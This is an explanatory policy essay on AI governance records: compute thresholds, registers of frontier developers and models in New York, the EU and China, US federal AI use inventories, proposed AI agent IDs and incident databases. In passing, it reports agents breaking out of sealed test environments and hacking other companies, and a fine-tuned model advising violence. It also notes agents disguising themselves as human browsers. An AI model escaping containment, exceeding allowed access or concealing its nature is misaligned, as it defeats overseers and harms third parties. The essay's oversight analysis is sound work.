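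Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, since the parameters don't have to be adjusted. A service that processed a trillion tokens a day with the 400-billion-parameter model from earlier would use 8 × 10^23 operations a day, and would match the training run's total in 45 days. Operation counts are also less informative when a model is in use. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that AI work also depends on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory, especially with long inputs or outputs. Epoch AI's more recent figures show the capacity to run AI agents growing by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for computing power measured in operations alone.

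Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the governance of compute, defend training thresholds as a first filter. They argue that a regulator can use the operation count to decide which models to look at, then use other evidence to decide what to require. The count is relatively easy to estimate, and developers know it roughly before training starts, when there is no model to test. Companies at the frontier have also mostly used better training methods to build more capable models, not to spend less, so the most capable model at any time is likely to be among those trained with the most compute.

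This defence is fairly convincing if the aim is to find the leading developers, but much weaker if the aim is to find every model above a fixed level of danger, because more such models will fall below the threshold each year. Lowering the threshold to catch them would also bring in many harmless models. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, but any new one would go out of date in the same way.

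The Bureau's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a moving standard. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule would have controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with some exceptions, including one for models less powerful than the best that anyone could already download. That standard would have risen as freely available models improved, but officials would have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, and people disagree about that more than about operation counts. The Bureau never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

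### Applying the five tests

The table compares the three possible registers, using the tests from the land records.

| Test | Chips | Data centres | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out one thing | Yes, by serial number | Mostly, by address, but "linked" sites may count as one | Poorly, since developers pause runs, restart them and build on old weights |
| Replicable | Yes for type and number | Fairly, for power and total speed | Only with detailed counting rules, and least reliably near a threshold |
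| Names who answers | The first buyer, but often not later ones | The operator, but often not the customers | The developer |
| Kept current | Poorly after the first sale, unless chips report their location | Well for buildings, poorly for customers | Little to update after the run ends, except for further training |
| Legal effect | Export licences depend on type, buyer and destination | Approved foreign sites can receive chips without a licence | Laws in the EU, California and New York depend on the count |

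Officials can find and count chips and data centres, but the hardest thing to establish about them is who is responsible for what happens inside. Training runs are nearly the opposite. A run's boundaries are vague and its size is open to argument, but whoever decided to start it and paid for it is usually a company that officials can identify and contact.

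## Registers of AI developers and models

Officials can usually find the company behind a large training run even when they can't measure the run exactly. They could therefore register the companies, or the finished models those companies sell. The best-known proposals would register models, but New York's register, which opened in November 2026, lists companies.

### A register that buyers would check

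In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield and colleagues proposed national registers of models around or slightly above GPT-4's level. Each developer would describe its model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the weights or the data files. In the United States, the office could be part of the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department, and existing export-control law might be enough to get it started.

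In 2026 Hadfield restated the idea with a longer list of what developers would report. A developer would disclose the training compute, the amount of data and the number of parameters. It would also disclose where the data came from, what tests it had run on the model's behaviour and safety, and what it knew about the model's capabilities and risks. It would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. Hadfield would set the compute threshold at the point where governments no longer know what companies are building, whereas legislators usually try to set it where danger starts.

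Only the government would see these details. Hadfield compares this to tax, where officials see a company's accounts but its competitors don't. Other laws could still require developers to publish some things. This seems a reasonable trade-off, but it makes errors harder to catch. Under a Torrens system, anybody buying a house can read its page in the register, so someone has a fair chance of noticing an error. If only a few officials can read a model's entry, they have to know enough to spot errors by themselves.

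Customers would do much of the enforcing. The 2023 version would make it unlawful for any company, individual or government to use the services of an unregistered model. The 2026 version would require commercial buyers to check that a model is registered and would penalize those that didn't. Employers already have to check that a new employee may work in the country, and banks that a business opening an account is properly registered. A developer that stayed off the register would lose its business customers, even if based abroad, and officials would not have to find every unregistered model.

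The same duty would let officials stop businesses from using a model. Suppose a hospital's software sends questions to a model on the developer's servers. The software would first look up the model's entry, perhaps before every question, and send the question only if the entry was valid. If another developer reported that a similar model could help people make a dangerous virus, officials could suspend the entry while they investigated. The hospital and every other business customer would have to stop using the model, whether or not its developer cooperated. For this to work, the office would have to publish at least each model's name and status.

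This power is hard to reconcile with the promise that registration sets no standards. An official who suspends an entry needs some rule about how much risk is too much, and a court would probably ask what the rule was. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a fuller version of the proposal that Hadfield co-wrote, recommends keeping licensing out of the register. But if officials can take a model off the market because they consider it dangerous, an entry works much like a licence. A sudden suspension could also do harm, for example if the hospital had no other model ready.

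Under the 2024 version, a developer would have to register a model that met any of these conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- Its training data came to at least 10^14 tokens.
- It uses at least 10^12 parameters for each token.
- It took at least 10^23 operations to train, and either its data came mainly from a high-risk field or it has made dangerous work in such a field easier. These fields include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that copies or improves itself.

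The developer would register before releasing the model publicly, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Fines would be a percentage of its turnover. McKernon and colleagues considered earlier registration and rejected it for now, because developers abandon many models and can't describe an unfinished one reliably. They conceded that a model could do harm before its release, and recent events make that risk more important. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in which developers' agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies.

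### What governments have built

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to file, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

The filing mostly covers who owns and runs the company. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the company to list every name it trades under, the addresses of its headquarters and each office in the state, and three contact people. A privately held company must name everybody who owns at least 5 per cent of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company names only owners of 50 per cent or more, and many have no such owner. The company renews the filing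 every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or something in the filing materially changes. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed and charges them for the scheme's running costs.

The Act requires a developer that releases a model to publish a report on its own website giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The Act does not require developers to send these reports or a list of their models to the office, so anyone who wants a list of frontier models has to compile it from company websites. The office could probably fix this without new legislation, since the Act lets it decide what else a filing must contain.

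A company that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. The attorney general might be able to ask for more, because penalties of up to $1 million cover failure to transmit a required document. The daily penalty applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a filing, but the Act doesn't define that term, only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Customers have no duty to check the list, and the section on filings contains no power to suspend a filing.

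Few people were working on this in its first months. Spangler reports that Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, the deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September, nearly six months after signing the Act. The attorney general's enforcement unit had chosen a leader by 17 November and was still hiring. A small staff can keep a list of a few companies, but judging whether those companies' quarterly risk summaries are honest is much more work. A proposed second version of the law would require independent audits from state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

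California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It requires developers to publish similar reports on their websites but does not create a register. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, so it learns that a company is covered mainly when the company publishes or sends something. This is probably workable for now because there are so few frontier developers. Illinois's own law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

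The European Union registers general-purpose AI models that pose *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the Union. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The *provider*, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when nobody has reported it, and the provider can ask for reconsideration after six months, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. The Commission must publish a list of these models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 52.6*.

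A notification only has to show that the model meets the condition. Most of what Hadfield would put in the register, such as the model's design, data and test results, stays in documentation that the provider keeps and hands over on request. But once a model is on the list, its provider must test it for systemic risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents.

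Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This power works through the provider rather than through customers. The Commission's AI Office began by requesting information, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

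China's system is the oldest of these. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file their name, the algorithm's type and purpose, and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. In August 2023 the government extended this requirement to generative AI services such as chatbots and also required a security assessment.

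Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate list of questions that it should not answer. In practice, a chatbot cannot launch to the public until its filing is accepted, and Hadfield describes the rules as licensing.

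The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, counted 302 generative AI services with completed filings at the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. A product that only calls a model someone else has filed goes through a lighter local registration and must display that model's name and filing number.

| | New York | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the register lists | Large frontier developers | No register | Models with systemic risk | Algorithms and generative AI services |
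| What triggers filing | A model over 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Not applicable | Usually 10^25 operations | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| What the company files | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Not applicable | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Company details, purpose, self-assessment, and test results for generative AI |
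| What the public sees | List of developers | Reports on developers' own sites | List of models | Lists of filed services |
| What follows from not filing | $1,000 a day, possibly more | Not applicable | Fines, or designation anyway | Fines or suspension of the service |

Each of these governments that has a register created it along with substantive duties. Hadfield and colleagues had proposed building a register first and seeing what it revealed before writing other rules. China comes closest to following that order. The policy analyst Matt Sheehan argued in 2023 that its algorithm register had become a tool officials could reuse as new kinds of AI appeared, and officials did reuse it for the 2023 chatbot rules. But they had originally set it up as part of a detailed regulation on what recommendation algorithms may do.

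### What counts as one model

A register of models needs a rule for when a changed model counts as a new one. When OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, the name covered eight models, and the largest was about a thousand times the size of the smallest. According to McKernon and colleagues, at least fifty models could be called GPT-3 by 2024. A full entry for each would be tedious, but a single entry for all of them would hide large differences between them.

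One proposal for registering model versions follows the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets different strengths of a drug share a registration. Developers could group versions into a family and fully describe only the version that ranks highest on each measure, such as compute, size or amount of data. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's previous highest value by 20 per cent. If that value were 2 × 10^26 operations, developers would only need to list the name of a version that used 2.3 × 10^26, but would need to make a full submission for one that used 2.5 × 10^26.

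Read literally, this rule lets a family grow substantially without a full submission, because each small increase raises the baseline for the next one. Four increases of 19 per cent would double the compute. Measuring from the last full submission would prevent this. The proposal also limits growth by requiring a new family for any model released more than two years after the first registration. To counter attempts to put every model in one family, it makes every member meet the requirements that apply to the most capable.

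A bigger problem is that very little extra training can change a model's behaviour a lot. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a publicly available model on many examples of insecure code. The model began writing insecure code, as they expected, but it also advised people unhappy with their spouses to hire a hitman. It would still count as the same model under a rule based on compute.

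New York largely lets developers decide when a modified model needs a new report. They must publish one when they release a "substantially modified" version, and each large developer's own safety framework explains how it decides what counts. Two companies could therefore classify the same change differently. The state can still hold each large developer to its published definition, because the Act penalises those that don't follow their own frameworks. California's law takes the same approach.

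The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have a clearer rule. A model begins with its large pretraining run, and it remains the same model however the same provider changes it afterwards. Under this rule, two officials would nearly always agree on how many models a company has. But as developers do more of their training after pretraining, one register entry could cover a model that has become far more capable since the company first reported it.

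If another company modifies the model, the guidelines normally treat that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25 operations. Someone could remove the safety training from an open-weight model with a tiny fraction of that and never appear in the register. New York's Act wouldn't cover them either, since a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to pass the threshold.

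A single product can also run several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users saw one name, but software sent easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasoned for longer. Hadfield points out that outside testers may not know which model answered a prompt, or whether the company has changed it since the last test. A customer checking a register would have the same difficulty. China requires products to display a filing number, which helps when a product uses one filed model, but a product that switches between several would need to log which one gave each answer.

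Companies normally use a new model themselves before they sell it, and the laws differ on whether this internal use triggers their requirements. China's generative AI rules don't apply to organisations that offer no service to the public. The 2024 registration proposal also leaves such models out, because it requires registration only once a model is publicly released. The EU's Act exempts some purely internal uses, but its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. New York's filing requirement covers companies that develop or operate a frontier model. A large developer must therefore file and send its quarterly risk summaries even if it never sells the model, but it doesn't have to publish a report on the model until it makes the model available to others.

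Open-weight models are easy to register but hard to withdraw from use. New York counts letting others copy a frontier model as deployment, and the EU requires notification of open models with systemic risk. But once people have downloaded the weights, they can run them on their own machines without checking a register. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check before using such a model internally. She adds that open-weight models are still considerably smaller than GPT-4 and so fall below her threshold. By compute, at least, that was already doubtful in 2024, because Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^25.

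### Registering the company instead

Registering companies instead of models avoids most of these problems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating a small number of large developers, chosen by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development, instead of regulating each model that crosses a threshold.

Like Hooker, they doubt that compute thresholds identify the risky models. They add that many of the dangers come from how a company operates. A thief might steal the weights before release, or staff might give a model too much access to internal systems. A company sets up remedies such as better security and whistleblower protection once for all its models. A spending threshold also keeps university groups and small firms from becoming subject to the rules because of one unusually large training run.

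A small company can build a dangerous model, perhaps by training it on a larger model's answers or by specialising in biology. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best while the companies that spend the most build the most dangerous systems, so cheaper training weakens it just as it weakens a compute threshold.

A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a frontier model and still fall below New York's revenue threshold because it had nothing on sale. It would not have to register and would face no fine for failing to report an incident. A threshold based on AI research spending would cover it, although companies could dispute what counts as AI research. New York adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own, which prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales.

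Officials can register both developers and models. The Food and Drug Administration registers businesses that make medical devices and has them list the devices they sell. New York could do the same by adding a list of models, each with a code, to its existing filing. Incident reports could then refer to a specific model instead of just its maker, and the office could tell whether several reports concerned the same model.

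### Applying the five tests

Company entries do well on the first three tests. A company has a legal name and an address, and is itself the responsible party. Two clerks would fill in most of New York's form identically, though they might differ on who ultimately owns a private company. Model entries do less well. The EU's rule on pretraining runs identifies a single model fairly reliably, but New York's phrase "substantially modified" does not, and a developer's account of a model's "capabilities and risks" depends heavily on which tests the developer ran. A model entry names the developer, but usually not anyone who has since modified a copy.

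Entries for models are harder to keep current than entries for developers, because models change much more often than details such as a developer's address. New York's two-year renewal would be far too slow for models. Checking twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues propose, would be better, but a developer might still release several versions in between. They rejected quarterly updates as too much work for too little new information. If customers had to check entries, developers would have a commercial reason to list a new version before selling it, but not to describe its risks accurately.

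A register's legal effect depends more on the statute behind it than on what it lists. A large developer that ignores New York's portal risks a fine of $1,000 a day, which might be less than the legal fees for registering. In the EU, a provider that fails to give notice of a model could be fined 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Under Hadfield's proposal, an unregistered developer would also lose its business customers until it registered.

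## Inventories of AI systems in use and identifiers for agents

Some governments keep inventories of AI uses because a register of models would not show that an immigration office uses a model to decide how closely to supervise somebody, or that a tax office uses one to choose whom to audit. Many systems used for such decisions are also far too small to reach any compute threshold. An inventory entry typically gives the system's purpose, the office that runs it, who built it, what data it relies on, whom it affects and what safeguards apply.

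Entry DHS-2408 in the US federal inventory is the *Hurricane Score*, which immigration officials used to estimate the likelihood that people they supervised outside detention would abscond. In the 2025 entry, the Department of Homeland Security wrote that the score made case reviews more consistent and efficient, and that it was "one of many factors" in managing a case. The department conceded that a wrong score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient. It also stated that the law precluded an appeal of the result.

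*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2024 entry was quite different. It gave bias as a possible source of error, as well as false positives (here, people wrongly marked as likely to abscond). It listed country of origin among the personal characteristics the model used, and it described a process for challenging the outcome. The department did not explain the changes, and someone who read only the 2025 entry would not know about them. The department retired the system in July 2026.

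### Do agencies fill them in?

In 2020, before agencies had to keep an inventory, David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues counted 157 uses of AI at 64 of 142 federal agencies. That December, a presidential order required agencies to publish lists of their uses, and Congress put the requirement into law in 2022. For fiscal year 2022, 20 large agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses.

The lists grew well before they became reliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared those first lists with the official instructions. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) states that 15 of the 20 had incomplete or inaccurate entries and two included systems the agencies later decided were not AI. The Small Business Administration published no list from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure,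 GAO Warns*. Its officials said this was partly because they believed they had no AI to report, although at least one reportable system was in use. The agency released its first public list in March 2026.

The combined public list, which leaves out the military, the intelligence agencies and much research, grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some of this fivefold growth appears to come from fuller reporting rather than greater use of AI. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of that year's increase. A NASA spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that the agency was reporting research projects it had previously left out, and that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

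Agencies now report most ordinary commercial tools in bulk. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, calls individual entries for these tools "impracticable", though agencies must still list any high-impact use separately. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. The form had no question about what data each office gave Copilot or who checked the results.

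The most detailed audit so far covers the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), auditors tested whether staff had completed the required fields and whether dates were consistent. They also looked for missing systems by reading other agency documents and interviewing officials. The IRS's internal list had 126 active uses in June 2025, of which 65 were exempt from publication. The auditors found at least one fault in 62 entries, about half. More than a quarter of the entries did not state how the system was supposed to help the agency.

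Missing entries are harder to count than faulty ones, because nobody has a complete list to compare against. The auditors found that the IRS had left out several tools that its criminal investigators used to gather information online, and AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. Other entries were very late. In November 2022, the IRS began work on a system to spot possible insider threats, but it did not list the system until June 2025.

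The IRS and GAO auditors sometimes disagreed about how many uses an inventory entry described. One entry covered a system that three business units used to select tax returns, one for research and two for audits. Another covered both a tool that translates computer code and a chatbot that answers questions about the code. GAO thought each should be split into more than one entry, but the IRS said each served a single purpose. Competent officials could therefore count the same software differently, so any total is somewhat arbitrary.

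### When an entry has consequences

Most entries in the federal inventory have no legal consequences. The exception is a *high-impact* use, where the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies decide which uses qualify. They have to answer more questions about these uses, and since April 2026 they have had to apply minimum safeguards to them or stop them.

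The Trump administration introduced the "high-impact" label in 2025 to replace two others, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". To track individual systems, Das and colleagues had to match entries from the two years, mostly by title, because the combined 2024 file had no identifiers and 704 of the 2025 entries also lacked them. They linked 1,332 uses. Of the 272 that agencies had labelled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 44 were not labelled high-impact in 2025. Agencies had presumed that 16 of these were high-impact but decided they were not, which required them to give a reason. They labelled the other 28 "not high-impact" without that presumption, which requires no reason, and gave none for 18 of them.

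The written reasons often did not address the system in question. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries in the "presumed but not" category. It also had two entries for PATTERN, which scores how likely federal prisoners are to reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact and the Bureau of Prisons did not.

Agencies often left out the extra information even for uses that kept the high-impact label. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required detail about how the agency was managing risks. The share of missing answers varied widely between agencies. In 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs stated publicly, for nearly all of its systems, whether they used personal information. In 2025, it left that question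 blank in every entry that Das and colleagues checked.

The April 2026 deadline is a small test of whether records improve when officials use them for enforcement. Several agencies added detail around that time, but some also removed the high-impact label from some uses. Veterans Affairs completed its answers on risk for most of its uses and moved the others into categories that didn't require such answers. Enforcement seems to have improved the entries that kept the high-impact label, but also to have given agencies a reason to remove it from others.

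### Registers in Europe

Britain's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* began as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026) reports that the number of records rose substantially after the standard became mandatory, to roughly eighty by 2025. Departments have no deadline for updating a record, and the rules state no penalty for failing to publish one. Eighty seems low for a whole central government, but no one can say how many are missing without an independent count.

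The Netherlands opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Studies reviewed by Das and colleagues found that Dutch organisations disclosed selectively and differed widely in how they managed their entries. Germany has at least five separate state and federal initiatives but no federal register, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). Both countries are still ahead of most. Only 18 per cent of countries require governments to disclose the AI they use, the lowest result for any indicator in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026).

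The European Union's planned database will also cover private companies. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Before selling a system for one of these uses, the provider must register its name and contact details, the system's purpose, the data the system uses, roughly how it works, and the countries where it is available. A public authority that uses the system must add its own entry, including a summary of how the system could affect people's rights. Private users don't have to, so the database won't show which private employers use hiring software.

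Anyone will be able to read most entries, but systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. A European version of the Hurricane Score would be in that section. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

A provider can also decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system's use is on the list, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that puts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption never covers profiling. The original Act requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasoning and still register the system, with a shorter entry.

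That shorter entry gives officials a list of the companies that have exempted themselves. Without it, officials would have to find each exempted system some other way before they could question the exemption. The Commission proposed abolishing the entry as an excessive burden, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final amendments appear to have kept it in a changed form, judging by Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

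Providers were originally due to start registering in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments, in force since July, moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the new date for the listed uses as 2 December 2027. The 2028 date is for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, and that AI generally isn't registered in this database.

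### Whom to sue when an agent acts

Inventories list the AI systems that an organisation knows it is using. They are little help to someone who has dealt with another party's AI agent and wants to know who is behind it.

Hadfield argues that courts will need a register of AI agents. To start a lawsuit, a claimant ordinarily has to name a defendant and deliver legal papers to them. American companies must file the name and address of someone who will accept those papers, so a customer with a complaint doesn't have to track down the shareholders. There is no equivalent filing for agents. This hardly mattered in mid-2025, when a user had to enter their own name and card details before an agent could buy anything, but developers want agents to work for days without the user.

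Her register would link each agent to a person or company responsible for it. Legislators would still have to decide whether the user or the developer is liable. They might eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names, as companies can. The register would then also need to record what each agent owns, and agents would need assets or insurance to pay claims. Companies could set up private registers, but these bind only their members, and a person harmed by an agent may not be a member.

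*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent. Two runs of the same system can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. The *deployer*, the company running the agent, would issue a code with one part for the system and another for the instance. The deployer would also attach the system's documentation, a link to past incidents, and the codes of any agents that created this one or that it created.

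Anyone who receives such an ID has to check that nobody changed it in transit, that the deployer named on it issued it, and that it belongs to this agent. Digital signatures can do much of this. But a genuine ID can contain wrong information. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its published documentation.

### What developers disclose about agents

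Few agents carry anything like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each, using public documents and correspondence with developers. It found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 fields, including 135 of the 240 fields on safety. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

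A second researcher reviewed every answer, and the team resolved disagreements about only 37 fields. That is encouraging, but two researchers are more likely to agree when one reviews the other's answers than when each fills in the form separately. The team also gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. Only four sent substantive comments, perhaps because the team, as outsiders, couldn't require them to reply.

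Websites would often struggle to recognise these agents. Only seven publish a stable name and a range of network addresses that a website can check. Six identify themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers and connect from home or local addresses, as a person would. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request so that a website can verify where it came from.

### A false order

Suppose an AI agent orders 40,000 pizza boxes, worth $18,000, through the website of a packaging firm in Ohio. It places the order in the name of a restaurant chain, but it is acting for someone the firm has never heard of. The firm prints the chain's logo on the boxes and sends an invoice. The chain replies that it didn't order anything, and the firm can't sell the boxes to anyone else.

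If the agent imitated an ordinary browser, the firm's logs show a network address and what looks like a person using Chrome. The firm may not realise an agent was involved. Its lawyer could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the internet provider to identify its customer, but that could easily cost more than the boxes.

If the agent signed its requests, the firm could find out which company ran it, though not which user gave the instructions. With a full ID, the firm could give that company the identifier for the exact run. The company's logs might show that another agent, run by a different company, had created this one to do the buying. The firm could then trace that other agent to its user, though it would probably need a court order to get the name. With Hadfield's register, the firm could look up the agent and find out where to send the legal papers. A court would still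 have to decide whether the user owed the money.

An ID would have prevented the loss only if the firm had checked it before printing, and even then it would not have shown that the agent was allowed to buy for the restaurant chain. The firm could have confirmed that equally well by phoning the chain or by checking proof of the chain's authorisation, in a form that works outside the chain's own systems. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes *local* identifiers, which mean something only within one organisation's systems, from *global* ones that anybody on the internet can use.

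### Privacy, numbers and short-lived agents

The most serious objection to agent IDs is probably privacy. If a personal assistant uses the same ID for months, the shops, clinics and political groups it contacts could combine their records and learn a lot about its user, much as advertisers do with cookies. Hackers or an overreaching government could also obtain the deployer's list of which user each ID belongs to. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting which parts of an ID each party can see, so that a shop can check only that the ID is valid, while the authorities can obtain the user's name when the law allows. This would help, but it can't stop someone who has lawfully learned the name from passing it on.

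Computers can issue codes automatically, as they already do for the certificates that secure websites, so identifiers could work even if there are far more agents than any office could register. A public register needs to list only those responsible for agents, so a company with a million agents could have a single entry. Chan and colleagues would also limit any requirement to settings where agents could do a lot of harm, such as making large payments or contacting people by phone.

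An agent may exist for only a few seconds, so its ID is useful only if the deployer keeps a record after it stops. Banks already have to keep records for set periods. If one agent creates hundreds of others, an investigator can use the links between their IDs to trace them back to the first. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that splits a harmful task among several sub-agents. But a user can break these links fairly easily by copying text from one session into another.

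The objection that dishonest users will avoid IDs altogether is harder to answer. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer has no deployer to issue an ID. Someone could also steal an ID, and its owner might have trouble proving the theft. Websites could refuse agents that don't have IDs, but Chan and colleagues recommended in 2024 that such agents generally keep their access. A website can also refuse such an agent only if it can tell that the agent isn't a person.

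This also weakens Hadfield's suggestion that officials could shut down a dangerous agent by cancelling its registration. A hospital that buys access to a model knows it is using one and can check the register, but the packaging firm had no reason to check. It could protect itself better by requiring every customer who wants credit, human or not, to prove which registered business they represent.

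### How these records do on the five tests

| Test | US federal inventory | EU high-risk database | Proposed agent IDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out one thing | Poorly, since many entries lack a lasting code and officials disagree about what counts as one use | Fairly, though a provider may keep changing the system | Yes, one run of one agent |
| Replicable | Yes for basic facts, but not for "high-impact" | Yes for basic facts, less so for exemptions | Yes for the code, less so for the safety information attached |
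| Names who answers | The agency, but not always its contractors | The provider and public users, but not private users | The deployer directly, and the user through its logs or a public register |
| Kept current | Updated yearly, but some systems appear years late | Providers must update entries, but registration has not started | Automatic when an agent starts, but deployers must keep the records afterwards |
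| Legal effect | Only for high-impact uses | Providers may not sell a listed system without registering it | None unless a law or the other party to a deal requires an ID |

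## Databases of AI incidents

After losing $18,000 on the pizza boxes, the packaging firm could at least report what happened so that others could watch for the same trick. Incident databases collect such reports. Officials can compile a register or inventory before anything goes wrong, but an incident database depends on somebody noticing an event and deciding to report it.

### From event to entry

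The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, includes both failures that are easy to notice and failures that are nearly invisible to the people they affect. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an example of each among the database's recent additions. In May 2026, an AI system reading names at a college graduation in Arizona reportedly skipped some graduates and announced others wrongly, which their families would have noticed at once. Hiring tools from the company Eightfold allegedly scored job applicants in secret, and an applicant who never gets an interview has no obvious way to learn that a score was the reason.

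Anyone can send the database a news article, court filing or other public source, and an editor decides whether it describes an incident. Under the current rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the editor must be able to say what happened, to whom and in what setting. The harm must be more than ordinary friction. The case must also pass a *but-for test*, meaning that without the AI, the same harm probably would not have happened in much the same way.

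Near harm counts too, but only if something outside the system prevented the damage. It is near harm when a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not when the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as intended. This rule keeps trivial events out, but it also means the database can't be used to find out how often safeguards succeed.

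The editor next checks whether the event already has an entry. If it does, the editor adds the new article or lawsuit to the existing entry. If it doesn't, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, chooses a date, and names the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever suffered the harm. Editors don't investigate whether the allegations are true, which is why so many titles contain "reportedly". Researchers can search the entries or download all of them.

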